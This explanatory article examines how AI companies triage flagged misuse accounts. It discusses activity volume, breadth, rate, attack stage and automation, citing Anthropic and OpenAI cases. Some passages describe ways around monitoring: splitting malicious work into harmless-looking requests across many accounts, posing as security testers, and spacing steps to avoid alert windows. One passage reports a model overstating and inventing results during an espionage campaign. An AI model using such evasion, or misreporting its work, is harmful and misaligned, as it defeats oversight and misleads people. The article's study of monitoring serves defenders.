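# Activity volume as a signal of severity in AI misuse monitoring

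## What misuse monitors see and how they rank cases

AI misuse monitoring means finding people who use AI models to do or prepare harm, and cutting off their access. The harms range from scams and covert propaganda to computer break-ins and planned violence. The companies that run the models do much of this work because they have the records of what each user typed and what the model answered. They find more suspicious accounts than their staff can investigate, so they have to rank the cases, a step called triage. An obvious way is to rank accounts by how much they do, but how well that works depends on whether the busy accounts are also the dangerous ones.

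Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its page *System Trust and Reporting*. That total includes users who broke the terms of service or connected from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so it does not measure how many users were dangerous. Some of the bans were also mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same months and reversed 42,000 bans. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Between these two extremes, people have to choose which cases to read closely.

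The *misuse actor* is the person or group behind the harm. An actor may hold dozens of accounts, and several actors may share a single account.

### From flag to ban

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic monitored Claude's use of computers after launching that ability in October 2024. One example is an account whose owner has Claude use a web browser to click the same button on a site repeatedly. The owner could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake visits.

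Classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, check the account first. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that each look for one kind of violation during the conversation, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When one flags a violation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the answer. Classifiers have to use little compute because they run over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They also score each exchange separately, and monitoring teams then typically combine the scores into a figure such as the share of a user's exchanges that broke a rule. The clicking account would appear harmless by this measure because no single click breaks a rule.

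Anthropic therefore added a second stage. A language model summarizes each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, and the model uses them to write an overall summary, usually for one user, that breaks down the kinds of use, analyzes possible harms and points to representative exchanges. It also assigns the activity to a harm tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide what a human should read, so this part of triage already depends on the kind of harm rather than on a count.

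Reading exchanges together can clear a user as well as incriminate one. Anthropic saw this when a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons wrongly flagged people who were discussing the news. The summary stage processed several flagged conversations at once and correctly labeled them harmless.

A human reviewer then reads the account summary and, if it points to a violation, also reads the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. Human raters judged 96% of the single-exchange summaries accurate enough to decide about harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues give no such figure for the account-level summaries, on which the ranking of users is based, but report that reviewers found them highly reliable.

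Notable cases go to investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they reconstruct what the actor was doing and how, identify the actor where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and share what they learned with the people who build the classifiers and sometimes with governments. Investigators also get cases that no classifier flagged from outside partners, public sources, and comparisons of accounts with typical usage. Anthropic gives a sudden spike in activity as an example of a warning sign in such comparisons.

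OpenAI's process is similar. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and review the user's behaviour over time. They then dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case to a smaller group, which rates the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

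In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user for possible violent activity. Human reviewers confirmed a violation and the company banned the account, but it did not tell the police because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that, according to Canadian police allegations, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge about eight months later. OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), then wrote to the Canadian government that the company would now refer the account to police under its revised criteria, which a case can meet even if the user never states the target, means and timing. O'Leary also disclosed that the perpetrator had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the person's name became public.

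Detection worked in that case, and the ban stopped the first account, but the reviewers misjudged how serious the case was. Their threshold concerned the content of the conversations, and as O'Leary describes it, no number of messages would have met it.

Child sexual abuse material is an exception to this weighing. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about it to the American clearinghouse NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Companies can report on that scale because much of the evidence doesn't require them to judge a user's intentions. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic filed in the same period, 12,614 came from matching an uploaded file against a database of known images.

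### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider sees requests and outputs, but it mostly does not see what users do with the answers or what they ask other companies' models.

The gap between what monitors see and the harm done is widest in the cases where knowing the harm matters most. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to pose as a dating agency for Indonesian men. Investigators inferred from the scammers' prompts that the group was working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but they could not verify either figure. The main evidence of the scam's effects was the business records that the scammers had pasted into ChatGPT.

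Another case in the same report poses a bigger problem for ranking accounts by activity. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that ran on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned all of this from a single account, and could have inferred almost nothing about the size of the organisation behind it from the account's request count.

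Investigators can use public sources to learn some of what their monitoring doesn't show. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces social media posts that ChatGPT had written to the website of a sham research institute. None of the articles on the site came from OpenAI's models. Of the 36 that the investigators sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. But the investigators could not establish how the Russian operators were related to a few people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

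Sometimes an actor's traffic runs under somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes a group of extortionists who stole an API key, the code that lets a customer's software call the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Volume, breadth, rate, severity, sophistication

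"A very active account" can mean three different things. The first is *volume*, the number of requests, messages or transactions an account makes. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's collection downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords left in the code. Volume also depends on who is counting. The apps passed through ten rented servers, but the extortionist may have made few requests to Claude, since a script only has to be written once.

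*Rate* is volume per unit of time. Another member of the same group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, or about one set a minute.

*Breadth* is the number of different kinds of harmful activity. A Russian espionage group in the collection used Claude to scout targets, run phishing campaigns, sort stolen data and keep access to hijacked accounts, so its misuse was broad regardless of how many requests it made.

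Security analysts usually measure breadth with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It divides these methods mainly into tactics and techniques. A *tactic* is the aim of a step, such as initial access, which means getting into a system. A *technique* is a way of achieving that aim, such as phishing, in which attackers send a deceptive message to trick someone into giving them access. An account that writes ten thousand phishing emails has used one technique, while an account that writes one phishing email, a piece of malware and a command that lists the users on the victim's network has used three. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) sorts 832 banned accounts this way. The catalogue covers only computer intrusions, so it offers no comparable count for a romance scam or a planned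 shooting.

*Severity* is how much harm a case has done or could do. The extortionists' case was severe by the amount of data lost, since they stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Other sources measure severity by money, lives, audience size or a score that an analyst assigns, and a case can rank high on one measure and low on another. The harm a case has done can also differ from the harm it could do. OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting.

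*Sophistication* is an actor's skill, resources and planning. The Russian group showed it when its AI agents checked whether security products were catching its malware and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Sophistication is distinct from severity, though for a long time it was a fair guide to severity in computer crime because large break-ins took skilled people. Anthropic now finds a hacktivist with stolen keys, assorted criminals and a state espionage operator all sustaining campaigns against many victims, and it no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

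### Why there are too many flags

Suppose that one account in 10,000 is malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For a million accounts the result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not malicious | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flagged accounts 99 are malicious, which is just under 1%. In general, with M for "malicious" and F for "flagged", Bayes' theorem gives

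P(M | F) = P(M) · P(F | M) / [P(M) · P(F | M) + P(not M) · P(F | not M)]

and when P(M) is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. People tend to guess a figure near 99%, because they overlook how rare the thing is to begin with. This is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same numbers for a medical test and then applied the reasoning to computer security.

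Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion must limit false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless events for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters far less. At the stricter false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds evidence from studies of power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its signals are false, though nobody had yet run such experiments with intrusion alarms.

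At ten minutes a case, one reviewer would need about 42 working weeks to read the 10,098 flagged accounts in the table. The table assumes one million users, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions. Acting on every flag without reading the case would punish about a hundred innocent users for each guilty one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

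A second test helps a great deal. If the summary stage were as accurate as the first detector and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would forward 98 of the malicious accounts and about 100 of the others, so about half of the forwarded accounts would be malicious. In practice, both stages read the same text and will share some of their mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

Even with no false alarms, a reviewer with 98 real cases and time for ten would have to know which are worst. Bayes' theorem in this form treats every malicious account alike, and Axelsson acknowledged that the analysis reduced the matter to whether or not there was an intrusion.

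Volume has long been used to find suspects. In an early report on computer misuse, which Axelsson quotes, James Anderson listed abnormal frequency of use and abnormal volume of data among the signs that someone is working under a stolen identity. He was comparing each user's activity with what was normal for that user. Using volume to rank accounts already under suspicion is different, and it is complicated by false flags. Heavier use produces more of them, so heavy users will be overrepresented among flagged accounts whether or not they are dangerous. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 10,000, independently each time, a user with 100 exchanges has a 1% chance of at least one false flag, and a user with 10,000 exchanges has a 63% chance.

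Counts still guide decisions. Constantin reported that, under rules OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT can end a chat that shows a fixation on violence, and the company may pause an account after several chats end this way. It therefore matters in practice whether more activity means more danger among accounts that a monitor has already flagged.

There are three broad views on whether more activity means a more severe case. The first is that it does, because an actor who does more, and more kinds of things, has put in more effort and has more chances to cause harm, so the busiest accounts should rank first. The second is that the kind of activity matters more than the amount, above all how far into an attack the actor uses the model and how much of the work runs without a human. The third is that severity depends on what happens to the victims, which neither the amount nor the kind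 of activity is enough to determine.

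## The view that more activity means more danger

The simplest argument for counting is about chances. Each phishing email might fool someone, and each server an attacker scans might turn out to be unprotected, so an actor who tries a thousand times will probably do more damage than one who tries ten times. Suppose that every harmful act has the same probability p of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The probability that n acts cause serious harm at least once is then

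1 − (1 − p)^n

If each act independently has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, the risk of at least one serious harm is about 10% for five acts and about 64% for fifty. The expected number of serious harms rises in proportion to the number of acts. A reviewer who knew nothing else about two accounts would do well to open the more active one first.

### Chronic offenders

Criminologists have found for decades that a few people commit a large share of crimes. In 1972 Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues reported that, among boys born in Philadelphia in 1945, 6% accounted for about 52% of the group's police contacts. Later research in the United States and elsewhere found that the most active 10% of a population account for roughly two thirds of its crime. Some criminologists concluded that courts should give the longest sentences to the most frequent offenders. A monitoring team that can investigate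 only a few accounts might likewise start with the busiest.

The pattern is weaker among offenders alone, because much of the concentration in the whole population comes from including the many people who commit no crimes. The most active 10% of offenders account for about 41% of crimes. Triage compares flagged accounts with one another, so this lower figure is the closer parallel. The studies also count offences without weighting them by severity, so a theft adds as much to the total as a stabbing.

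The argument from frequency to severity needs evidence that frequent offenders also commit the worst crimes. Piquero, Jennings and Barnes (2012) reviewed the research in *Violence in criminal careers* and found that violence is rare in most criminal careers and that a small group of chronic offenders commits most of it. These offenders seldom specialise in violence, but they offend more often, so at least one of their offences is more likely to be violent. The criminologist David Farrington wrote in 1998 that violent offences are "essentially committed at random" in prolific careers (quoted in *Predicting the Violent Offender*). This is the formula above with the same p for everyone.

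Some evidence counts against an equal p. Lynam, Piquero and Moffitt (2004), in *Specialization and the Propensity to Violence*, found support for specialisation in violence in self-reports of offending, but not in official records. An AI company's logs, like official records, capture only part of what an actor does, so they could make actors appear more alike than they are.

The assumption that every attempt is equally likely to cause harm matters a great deal for skilled actors. An actor who makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of serious harm, has a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. An actor who makes ten attempts, each with a 30% chance, has a 97% chance. Skill and careful choice of targets raise the chance of harm per attempt, and they can also lower the number of attempts, because an actor who usually succeeds doesn't need to try as often.

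### Breadth as a sign of resources

The argument for counting techniques is that writing malware, running phishing campaigns and moving through a victim's network used to be separate trades, so a group that did all of them probably had several specialists and the money to pay them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, write that only the most technically sophisticated actors could once work across the whole kill chain, the sequence of stages from scouting a target to doing the final damage. The median actor among the 832 banned accounts they analysed used 16 ATT&CK techniques. They note that five years earlier, that range might have pointed to a mature and well-resourced operation. They also list the number of techniques among the attributes that threat-intelligence teams typically use to assess an actor.

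Guru and colleagues no longer trust this inference, because a model can now do the work of the missing specialists. Anthropic describes a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali, who used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance platform. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards, and its functions included identifying callers by voice and flagging people who used encryption.

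A defender of counting can reply that such a person is no less dangerous for working alone, because breadth measures what an account can do, however many people are behind it. But breadth measures this only if the techniques worked, and an account that asked for help with 16 techniques may have succeeded with none of them.

### Risk-based alerting

Corporate security teams already rank cases by adding up activity. Their software raises an alert whenever something on the network matches a rule for suspicious behaviour, and most alerts are false. Under *risk-based alerting*, which practitioners proposed in 2018 and the software company Splunk popularised, analysts do not read each alert separately. The system works in three steps:

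1. It collects all the alerts in one place and gives each a number of points, for example according to how serious the author of the detection rule considered that behaviour.
2. It can add points if the alert concerns an important machine, such as the server that controls logins for the whole network.
3. It looks at everything recorded against one user or machine over a period, and calls for a human if the points pass a threshold or if the alerts span several ATT&CK tactics within, say, a day.

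Suppose a PDF reader crashes, somebody creates a new user account, and a large amount of data leaves the network. Each event is common and harmless by itself, but together they might mean that a malicious document installed malware that is now sending files out. If a monitoring system gives the events 20, 30 and 40 points and alerts an analyst when one machine reaches 80 points within a day, only the three together trigger an alert.

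*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that working systems commonly use scores that combine several signals. Banks apply a related idea when they flag a card used unusually often, and some intrusion detection systems rank alerts by whether they form a plausible attack sequence.

Companies that adopted risk-based alerting have reported large gains. In one, the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%, and another cut its alerts by 80%. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, considered these reports anecdotal and carried out the first systematic test. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer FKIE institute and RWTH Aachen University in Germany, used eight sets of alerts in which they knew which alerts came from a staged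 attack. They scored every alert in five ways:

- *Severity level* is the rating that the rule's author assigned.
- *Accumulation* is the number of alerts on the same machine at about the same time.
- *Variety* is the number of different detection rules that those alerts triggered.
- *Rarity* is higher for kinds of alert that seldom occur.
- *Aperiodicity* is higher for alerts that do not recur on a regular schedule.

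Their main measure was the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The averages over the eight sets, using the best time window for each method, were:

| Method | Time window | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All five combined | Mixed | 0.92 |
| Variety | One hour | 0.87 |
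| Accumulation | One minute | 0.81 |
| Severity level | None | 0.72 |
| Aperiodicity | One day | 0.57 |
| Rarity | One day | 0.48 |

The researchers chose the combined score's weights for each set using only the other seven, so they did not tune the method on the alerts it had to rank. One set contained 1,819 alerts, of which 51 were true. An analyst who read the top 10% would have found 50 of the true alerts if the list was ranked by the combined score, but only about eight if it was ranked by severity level.

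These results are good evidence that counting alerts helps, and they support counting the different rules triggered more strongly than counting total alerts. A misconfigured program can trigger one rule thousands of times, whereas an attack with several steps tends to trigger different rules. Counting total alerts can even mislead. On one dataset, counting over an hour gave an AUROC of 0.00, which means that practically every false alert ranked above every true one, although that recording lasted only 11 minutes and contained just two kinds of alert. Similarly, Anthropic's nuclear-weapons classifier wrongly flagged people discussing the news, and repeated flags from it would have raised a user's total without adding new kinds of flags.

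However, Uetz and colleagues tested whether alerts were real, not whether a higher score meant a worse attack. Their method would help a reviewer find the 99 malicious accounts among 10,098 flagged ones, but it may not help choose the ten worst. The alerts also lacked consistent ATT&CK labels, so the researchers counted detection rules and could not test the popular threshold for the number of tactics. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company's network, though the method did as well there as anywhere.

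An attacker who knows about the scoring can also leave long gaps between steps, so that the alerts never fall into the same time window. Uetz and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds, because a single step often triggers several rules. On an AI service, an actor can also spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic found an Iranian operator who built malware and phishing pages through free accounts in 16 separate organisations, breaking the projects into web-development requests that each appeared harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work up. Adding up points separately for each account would have missed much of this activity unless someone had first linked the accounts.

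### Cheap and comparable numbers

Counting takes very little computing power. The five-part score processed 413 alerts a second, or about 36 million a day, on one thread of a desktop computer, and it needed no training data. Uetz and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone proposing a method that needs more resources, such as a language model that reads the alerts, should have to show that it ranks alerts better.

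Counts also leave less room for personal judgement. Two analysts who count the requests in a log should get the same number, but they may disagree about whether a user's violent plans are credible. Uetz and colleagues left the extra points for important machines out of their test because they considered such adjustments largely subjective. A company can also use counts to compare months or actors, if it keeps the unit and the period the same. Anthropic's figures on the copying of its models show how hard it can be to keep them the same.

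### Cases where volume is much of the harm

Some kinds of misuse cause harm through the volume of activity itself. *Architectural Tactics for Big Data Cybersecurity Analytic Systems* (2018), a review of security software, describes a system that ranks alerts by the amount of network traffic behind them, because its designers considered sudden surges the most serious threat. This makes sense for flooding attacks, which send a server more traffic than it can handle.

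*Distillation*, a comparable case among AI models, means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but it is misuse when a company secretly harvests a competitor's answers. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and the operators used the transcripts to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

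The accusation is disputed. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute who called such claims an attempt to hold back China's technology. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) later made similar accusations in a joint advisory that names Alibaba and five other companies.

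The campaign's reported size depends on when and how investigators count its activity. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told American senators that 25,000 fake accounts had generated nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Three months later, the published total was five times as large, for a partly overlapping period. Heavier summer traffic may explain some of the increase, and investigators may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba by then.

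Comparisons between companies have the same problem. These are the minimum totals that Anthropic published for five of them in September 2026, with the daily averages they imply:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
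| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but its daily rate is less than a third of DeepSeek's. Ranking the two by volume would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by rate.

More exchanges give the copying company more training data, so volume is a reasonable first measure of the harm, but the harm probably doesn't grow in proportion. Anthropic found in its research that a company can get significant uplift from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A small number of requests can also matter a great deal early on. One lab sent just over 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful tricks in a much larger campaign.

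Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The wide range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in other languages. Google's systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. According to the group, distillation mainly endangers the companies that build and sell models, and usually not ordinary users. Anthropic sees a wider danger, because the copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards.

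Even at Alibaba's peak, traffic averaged only about 850 exchanges per account per day, which a legitimate customer running automated software could reach. The companies also spread their requests over several AI providers to avoid detection by any one of them, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Investigators therefore see the total volume only after working out which accounts belong together. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them at once.

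The harm done by a network of dating apps was even harder to see in a single exchange. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had built more than 20 apps and filled them with characters played by Claude, while telling customers that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Customers got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more. The studio also hired real people for video calls with suspicious customers.

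Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange. A classifier that scored each exchange separately would have found almost nothing. The message count is a fair guide to the scale of the scheme, because the studio made money by keeping people talking. It comes to at most about 94 messages per victim. The count is a poorer guide to what each person suffered, because some customers told the characters about serious illness or acute distress, and their messages add no more to the total than anyone else's.

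In both cases, however, investigators already knew what kind of harm they were measuring. A companion app that told its customers they were talking to a machine could send the same 2.36 million messages without deceiving anyone, and a software company could make 3 million requests a day for its own products. Volume shows how large a harm is once investigators know what the activity is, but during triage they have to rank cases before they know that.

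The total harm an actor does is the number of acts times the average harm per act. The average varies little among dating scams that charge similar prices, so sorting them by messages sent would come close to sorting them by money lost. Counting acts is therefore reasonable within one kind of misuse, but in a queue that mixes kinds, the average harm can vary far more than the count. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's collection started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of a victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

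## The view that the kind of activity and its automation matter more

When the harm per act varies this much, what actors do with the model may be more informative than how often they do it. Proponents of the second view therefore rank cases by how far into an attack the actor uses the model and how much of the attack the model carries out without a person directing each step.

The stage matters because each step of an attack depends on the ones before it. Suppose that an intrusion has six stages and that each succeeds half the time, independently of the others. An actor who is about to begin has a 1.6% chance of completing all six, while an actor who has completed four has a 25% chance. In general, with k stages, j of them completed, and a probability q of success at each, the chance of finishing is

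q^(k − j)

A single request for help with working inside somebody else's network is enough to show that the user has already broken in, or is a security tester with permission to be there. Someone may write malware all week and never get past the first stage of an attack.

Automation matters because a group can attack only as many victims as its staff have time for. If a model does 90% of the work on each attack, the same staff could in principle run ten times as many.

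The main evidence for this view comes from Guru and colleagues' study, in which the median banned account had used 16 ATT&CK techniques.

### How the study worked

The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts whose records had enough detail to map the owner's methods onto ATT&CK. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. This gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, counting sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of a technique.

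That is about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, so an observation seems to be one technique seen in one account, however many times the owner used it. The study therefore tests the range of techniques each account used, and it doesn't report how many requests the accounts made.

### The ARiES score

To compare breadth with danger, the researchers needed a measure of danger. They developed the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

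| Part | Points | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's intent is, the actor's technical skill, signs from threat intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the model's part in the operation |

Claude grades technical skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools, considering, for example, how much expertise the work requires and whether the actor uses custom-built or common tools. The interface points are highest for the API and for agentic coding tools such as Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. The impact points come from Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators' judgement. The total places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

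Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that the score would still be informative when one was absent or unknown. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a working exploit that spreads by itself, with no harmful intent. In another, a user openly sets out to build malware and succeeds, but investigators find no evidence that anyone has used it. Both cases would score zero under multiplication because one factor is zero, but a monitoring team would want to see them.

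If the malware builder gets 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, the total is 55. A drawback of adding the points is that an actor can reach a middling score without having hurt anyone. Guru and colleagues accept this, and describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, rather than a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

### Breadth, skill and interface

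Three features that analysts have traditionally used to judge an attacker turned out to say little about the score:

| Feature of the account | Relation to the ARiES score |
|---|---|
| Number of techniques | r = 0.27 |
| Technical skill | r = 0.28, with skill removed from the score |
| Interface | No statistically significant difference |

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relation with the other accounts for. For breadth, that share is about 7%.

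The usefulness of breadth for triage depends on how often it would put two accounts in the right order. If the number of techniques and the score were both normally distributed, the account with more techniques would have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the alert experiments by Uetz and colleagues, counting the different detection rules that fired put a true alert above a false one 87% of the time. The two studies used different data, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that variety is much better for finding attacks among false alarms than for ranking the attackers.

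Skill is part of the score, so it would correlate with the total even if it were unrelated to the other parts. The researchers therefore removed it from the score before calculating the correlation. This hardly changed the ranking of the accounts. The rank correlation between the scores with and without skill was 0.96, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order.

An actor's skill was also a poor guide to how many techniques they used. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the least skilled actors used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

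The finding about interfaces is odd, because ARiES gives extra points for using the API and agentic tools. People who used only the chat window must have earned as many points from other factors, unless the interface adds few points. The choice of interface also could not have distinguished many accounts from one another, since 80% of the actors misused Claude Code.

### The stage of the attack

Most actors used the model to prepare for attacks. Two thirds (560 accounts) developed malware with it, about 65% disguised files or code so that security software would not recognise them, and about 55% worked on disabling or bypassing that software. Far fewer used it inside a network they had broken into. 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, or going from one machine or account to others within the network.

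Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Guru and colleagues report that no other technique predicted the score nearly as well. Several other activities that follow a break-in were three to five times more common among the highest-risk actors than in the whole group. They include stealing stored passwords, packaging collected data, and installing web shells, which are hidden programs that let an attacker control a hacked web server. The highest-risk and lowest-risk actors were about equally likely to use spearphishing (phishing aimed at particular people) and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on many sites). Credential stuffing can produce an enormous number of login attempts, so an account can be very busy with an activity that barely distinguishes it from the lowest-risk accounts.

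A ten-point gap is not large on a 100-point scale, and part of it may come from the scoring itself, which weights lateral movement more heavily than most activities. Still, a reviewer who started with these accounts would have 54 cases to read instead of 832. Technique counts offer no such obvious starting point, because half of the accounts used 16 or more techniques.

The change over time also suggests that the stage of an attack indicates severity better than the number of techniques used. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16 but the mix changed. Account discovery, which includes listing the users of a network the attacker has already entered, became 8.9% more frequent, and automated data theft 6.2% more frequent. Phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malware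 and other tools by 12%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk, but they also saw more actors with low or middling skill using the model in live operations.

### GTG-1002

Guru and colleagues rely most on the case of an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public two months later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's investigators confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them. The investigators took ten days to map the operation, and banned the accounts as they found them.

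The group used Claude Code as the worker in a larger automated system. Its *scaffolding*, the code and tools built around a model so that it can carry out many steps by itself, worked roughly like this:

1. A human operator chose a target.
2. A control program divided the attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several Claude agents.
3. The agents carried out the tasks with ordinary security-testing software, which the group had connected to Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other programs.
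4. The control program collected the results, kept track of how far the attack had got, and used what the agents had found to set the next tasks.
5. At a few points the system waited for a person to approve the next stage.

People decided whether to go from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details to go further into the network, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. By the simple calculation above, the same people could have run five to ten times as many operations as by hand. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

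The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, so counting the steps it completed would overstate how far the attack had got.

The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Each task looked legitimate when Claude saw it on its own. This is a problem for the view that the kind of activity matters most, because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can misidentify the activity.

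### Ordinary breadth, unusual rate

GTG-1002 received the maximum ARiES score of 100. It had used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, a range that Guru and colleagues call comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk actors. A ranking by number of techniques would probably have placed the group high, since 30 is nearly twice the median, but it would have been among dozens of less serious actors and below several low-risk actors who had used more than 30.

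Guru and colleagues conclude from such cases that the highest-risk actors are not always the loudest or most prolific. GTG-1002 fits this conclusion in the number of techniques it used, but not in the speed of its activity. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic describes such rates as physically impossible for a person and uses them as evidence that the model was working by itself. The company also reports that the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection. The case is therefore good evidence against ranking actors by the number of techniques they use, but it gives some support to monitoring the rate of requests.

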